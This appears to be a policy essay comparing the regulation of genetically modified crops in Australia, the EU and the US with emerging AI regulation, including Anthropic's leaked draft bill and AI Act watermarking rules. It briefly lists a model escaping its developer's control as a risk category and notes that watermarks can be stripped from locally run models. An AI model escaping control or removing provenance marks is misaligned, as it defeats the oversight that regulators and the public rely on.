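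One way to avoid deadlock is to give the decision to a single official. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff propose Australia's Gene Technology Regulator as a model for AI. They admire its single purpose of protecting people and the environment, its expert committees and its public consultations. Yusoff explains in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* that Australian law prohibits any work with a GMO unless it falls into a permitted category. For higher-risk work, the regulator consults a technical committee, prepares a risk assessment and decides on the licence. Ministers can set policy and issue guidelines but take no part in individual applications.

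The regulator never weighs economic benefits. This keeps the assessment simple but would be awkward for an AI model that was both risky and very useful. Yusoff accepts that a similar scheme would probably curb AI innovation, whereas the earlier joint article argued that this kind of regulation saves innovation. Yusoff counts 944 applications for the two main types of licence since 2001, or about 40 a year. A regulator of frontier models might have a similar workload, but one that examined every AI product would have far more work. Yusoff proposes leaving some of the checking to committees inside hospitals and companies, like the 231 biosafety committees that already oversee gene technology in Australian institutions.

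However, Australian governments have also disagreed about GM crops. After the regulator licensed GM canola for commercial growing in 2003, the main canola-growing states stopped farmers from planting it, citing the effect on their markets. Most of them later lifted their bans, but Tasmania still bans GM crops. An independent regulator can give a company a clear answer on safety, but other governments may still keep the product out for other reasons.

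The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would leave the final decision to a court. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the government did nothing, or lost in court, the developer could go ahead.

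Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic's draft bill provides some of that authority, but critics thought it was far too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence and could be paid by the companies they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

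Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides some state AI laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

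A court would at least reach a decision, and a judge is harder to lobby than a committee of ministers. But under the leaked draft, the government would have to prove that disaster was "imminent". GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the AI Security Institute's simulated network showed a dangerous capability, but not that anyone was about to use it, so on this evidence alone the government would probably lose. Under GMO law, a finding like this would give the authorities a reason to withhold approval until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked.

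## Labelling, tracing and the effect on products and investment

Authorisation makes a GM soybean legal to sell but doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy it. The EU requires companies to trace and label GM products, and most European food manufacturers have avoided GM ingredients so that they don't have to use the label. To judge how much the licence contributed to Europe's shortage of GM products, we therefore need to know how much of the shortage buyers caused.

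### From the ship to the shelf

The tracing rules come from the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003), which covers GMOs and the food and feed made from them. Each authorised GMO has a unique identifier, a code for looking up information about the specific DNA insertion it carries. One widely traded herbicide-tolerant soybean has the code MON-Ø4Ø32-6, where MON stands for Monsanto, its developer.

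An importer must state in writing that a shipment contains GMOs and give the buyer the codes that identify them. Each company in the chain passes this information to the next and keeps it for five years, with a record of its supplier and its customer, so that authorities can find and withdraw a product if a problem appears. Bulk cargoes usually mix several GM varieties, so a trader need only list the codes of all the varieties that went into the mixture. Shoppers get a label with words such as "This product contains genetically modified organisms".

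A mill that crushes the beans must tell its customer that the oil comes from GMOs, but it need not pass on the codes. Refined oil contains almost no DNA, so a laboratory usually can't distinguish GM soybean oil from any other. The label on the bottle therefore depends entirely on paperwork going back to the beans.

A product needs no GM label if authorised GMOs make up at most 0.9% of an ingredient and their presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. Suppose a ship carries GM soybeans, and a few left in the hold mix with its next cargo of conventional beans. If GM beans make up 0.5% of the second cargo, it needs no GM label, but at 2% it does. A trader who adds 0.5% on purpose must also label the cargo.

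The 0.9% allowance covers only GMOs that the EU has authorised. In 2006, traces of LL601, an experimental GM rice from the German company Bayer, turned up in American long-grain rice. The EU demanded proof that shipments were free of it, and American rice exports to Europe fell sharply. In 2011, Bayer agreed to pay rice farmers up to $750 million.

Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no GM label, because Regulation 1829/2003 covers food produced *from* a GMO but not food produced *with* the help of one. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for animals, so shoppers see no label for the main use of GM crops in Europe. Some producers use voluntary labels for milk and eggs from animals raised without GM feed, such as Germany's "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering").

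### Marking what AI produces

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish the output must label it visibly only if it is a deepfake or text that informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, so there is hardly any experience of it yet (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

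By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no single marking technique meets all the requirements, so the code calls for at least two for most content. These are signed metadata, which is a record of origin attached to the file, and a watermark in the content itself. Signatories must also give the public a free way to check whether content came from their system, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media.

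A text watermark slightly changes which words the model chooses. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector designed to find the pattern can estimate the likelihood that the model was involved. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that watermarking harms the quality of very short texts, so the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The watermark Anthropic has announced for its model Claude does not identify the user, the organisation or the conversation.

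The GMO records identify a particular product and its supplier, whereas Claude's watermark shows only that Claude produced the text. Unlike paperwork, a watermark stays in the text when somebody copies it. But short texts may carry no watermark, and a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can often remove the watermarking. The AI Act has no records to use when detectors cannot identify a text as AI-generated, unlike GMO law, which relies on records for oil that no laboratory can identify as genetically modified.

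Article 50 also has no numerical threshold like the 0.9% rule. Inspectors can measure the share of GM soybeans in a cargo, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of an essay is AI-generated. Article 50 exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who write a release themselves and use Claude to tidy or translate it may still end up with a marked document.

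### Information or stigma

A deepfake label on a video of a politician is useful because viewers mainly want to know whether the event happened. The words "genetically modified" on a bottle of oil are less useful, because they describe how breeders made the plant but not its new trait or which herbicides farmers sprayed on it. They are also not evidence of danger, since EFSA has already assessed the product. People who object to genetic modification itself still need the label to make their choice.

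Whether such a label puts other people off seems to depend on what they already think. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a GM tomato paste that was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste. They sold about 1.8 million cans before demand fell and they withdrew it in 1999. Shoppers had bought the labelled paste for more than two years, so the label alone cannot explain why demand fell. In the United States, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that labelling reduced opposition to GM food by 19% in Vermont, which briefly required labels in 2016. Few Europeans could have become used to labelled GM food in this way, because manufacturers had changed their recipes and shops sold hardly any of it.

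Early signs suggest that people also think less of content when they know it is AI-generated. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli, a Cambridge researcher, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI generated something. Search Engine Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had abandoned an earlier watermarking plan after a company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

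That survey is a poor guide to what will happen now, because several major providers are adding watermarks at the same time and users have fewer alternatives without them. The stigma also works differently. A GM label informs the person buying the food, but someone who pays for ChatGPT already knows that AI wrote the text. The watermark lets somebody else find out, such as a teacher or a client, which may embarrass the user.

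### How long approval took

*Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports that approval took an average of 1,763 days in the EU between 1996 and 2015, against 2,467 days in the United States between 1998 and 2015. These figures seem to contradict the usual economic complaint about GMO law, which is that long waits drove innovation out of Europe.

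However, the American total is measured from a company's first request to grow the crop in a field trial, while the European total is measured from its application for approval, which often already includes results from American field trials. The breakdown below gives the average number of days for each step. The steps do not add up exactly to the totals because some crops lacked a date for one of the steps.

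| Step | United States, 1998–2015 | EU, 1996–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | 1,614 | Before the clock starts |
| Handling by a national authority | No such step | 263 |
| Safety review | 889 | 929 |
| Decision by the Commission and governments | No such step | 594 |
| Whole process | 2,467 | 1,763 |

The study therefore does not compare the totals. *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Smart 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the whole study, gives a better comparison. The safety reviews can be compared, and for 26 crops that went through both systems they took an average of 686 days in the United States and 995 in the EU, even though American regulators had approved every one of the crops first. The EU still had to make a political decision after its review.

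Approvals also slowed in the United States, where ministers did not vote on GM crops. Companies that entered the American system from 1998 onwards spent about three years longer in it than earlier entrants. The study suggests that officials became more cautious after a series of scares, such as the discovery in human food of StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals. Staff shortages and a new round of public comments probably added to the delay. Giving AI licensing decisions to a single agency would therefore prevent delays caused by ministerial votes, but several other causes would remain.

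Smart also cites an industry estimate that a new GM crop cost $136 million to bring to market between 2008 and 2012, including $35 million to meet regulatory requirements. The leading AI developers could easily afford a similar sum, but many start-ups could not.

### Where the products and the money went

The US and EU systems differ far more in what they approved than in how long they took. According to Smart's data, the United States had approved 94 GM crops by the end of 2015, almost always for cultivation. The EU had approved 62, but only two of the 65 EU applications in the data were for cultivation.

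The best-known company to leave was BASF, a German chemical firm. The application to grow its Amflora potato, which produced starch for industry, dated from August 1996, and the Commission approved it in March 2010. In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing crops intended only for Europe. It said this was because most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. The wait of more than 13 years probably didn't help, but BASF left after it had won approval, and it would not have had more customers under a faster procedure.

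Comparing food with animal feed is a better way to separate the effect of the law from that of the market. The EU imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans for feed, but they hardly appear in food. Slow approval cannot explain this difference, because an EU authorisation usually covers a soybean for both uses, which become legal on the same day.

Retailers' decisions explain much of the scarcity of GM ingredients in European food. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen food chain, announced that it would remove them from its own-brand products, and by the spring of 1999 other large European supermarkets had followed. They acted before governments declared the moratorium in June 1999 and about five years before the present tracing rules applied. Those rules later made the boycott easier to maintain, because suppliers had to disclose GM ingredients. Meat and milk from animals fed GM crops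 needed no label, which made it easier for retailers to leave them out of the boycott.

Buyers can force a product off the market even after regulators approve it. The United States cleared Monsanto's insect-resistant NewLeaf potatoes in the mid-1990s, but fast-food chains and makers of frozen chips rejected them, and Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001.

Governments did more of the damage to cultivation. Field trials in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, while activists were destroying test crops and new authorisations had stopped. The voting deadlock and national bans then kept nearly all GM crops out of European fields, whether or not farmers wanted to grow them.

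Paarlberg, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *The uptake of new crop science*, try to explain why governments acted this way. They compare GM crops with the Green Revolution, the high-yielding wheat and rice that spread quickly across Asia from the 1960s, and list six conditions that help a new seed to succeed:

- People agree that the world urgently needs more food.
- Farmers see an immediate benefit.
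- The public trusts the institutions that supply the seed.
- There are no new fears about food safety.
- Environmental groups do not campaign against it.
- No simple test can detect the altered genes.

The Green Revolution met all six, while GM crops met only the second. The timing of their arrival in Europe was also unlucky. American GM soybeans began reaching European ports in March 1996, the same month officials admitted that beef from cattle with mad cow disease could kill people. Over the next three years, opposition to GM food rose by 20 percentage points in both Britain and France. Campaigners could also check products for GM proteins with test strips that cost $4 to $6 each.

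Two cases cannot show which of six conditions mattered most, especially when the researchers chose the conditions knowing how both cases had ended. But Paarlberg and colleagues also found that farmers almost always adopted GM seeds quickly where governments allowed them. In Brazil and India, some farmers planted smuggled seed before it was legal. This suggests that public mistrust kept GM crops out of fields mainly by changing what governments permitted. Retailers, however, could respond to mistrust directly when deciding what to sell.

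### How writers on AI read this history

The abstract of Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* begins with the apparent similarity between GMOs and AI. It describes a long-awaited invention that came from American public research funding and mostly American companies. Most scientists and policymakers consider its products safe, but some commentators warn that misuse could cause a global catastrophe.

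The comparison is weakest on safety, because AI developers are far more worried about the dangers of AI than seed companies were about those of GM crops. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas Monsanto never issued a comparable warning about its maize.

The same history encourages people who want to pause AI development. In the late 1990s, fairly small protests helped to bring about a moratorium within about three years. The protesters faced rich companies with large lobbying budgets and could not point to any disaster that GM crops had caused. Public opinion moved partly because of events that had little to do with GM crops, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

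However, the protesters also had allies in government. Green politicians were environment ministers in France and Italy, two of the five countries behind the June 1999 declaration. Supermarkets could also give in easily, because conventional soybeans were available and the first GM crops saved farmers work and money but brought no benefit that most shoppers would notice.

More than a billion people use AI, and a boycott would require them to give up something they chose for themselves, often without an equivalent replacement. In this respect AI is more like GM animal feed, which the EU kept importing through years of political hostility because livestock farmers depended on it. Governments also have more to lose by refusing AI. A country that refused GM maize gave up some farm income, whereas many governments see AI as a source of military and economic power and fear falling behind if they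 stop alone.

Europe may still influence AI beyond its borders, as it did with GM crops. Paarlberg and colleagues argue that most governments outside the Americas followed its cautious example on GMOs. Axios reports that Anthropic is already applying its new marks "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Cheap tests made it easier for Europeans to refuse GM crops, and the AI Act now requires developers to make their models' output detectable too. This will make it easier for publishers and universities to refuse AI-written text, even if nobody has refused the model a licence.
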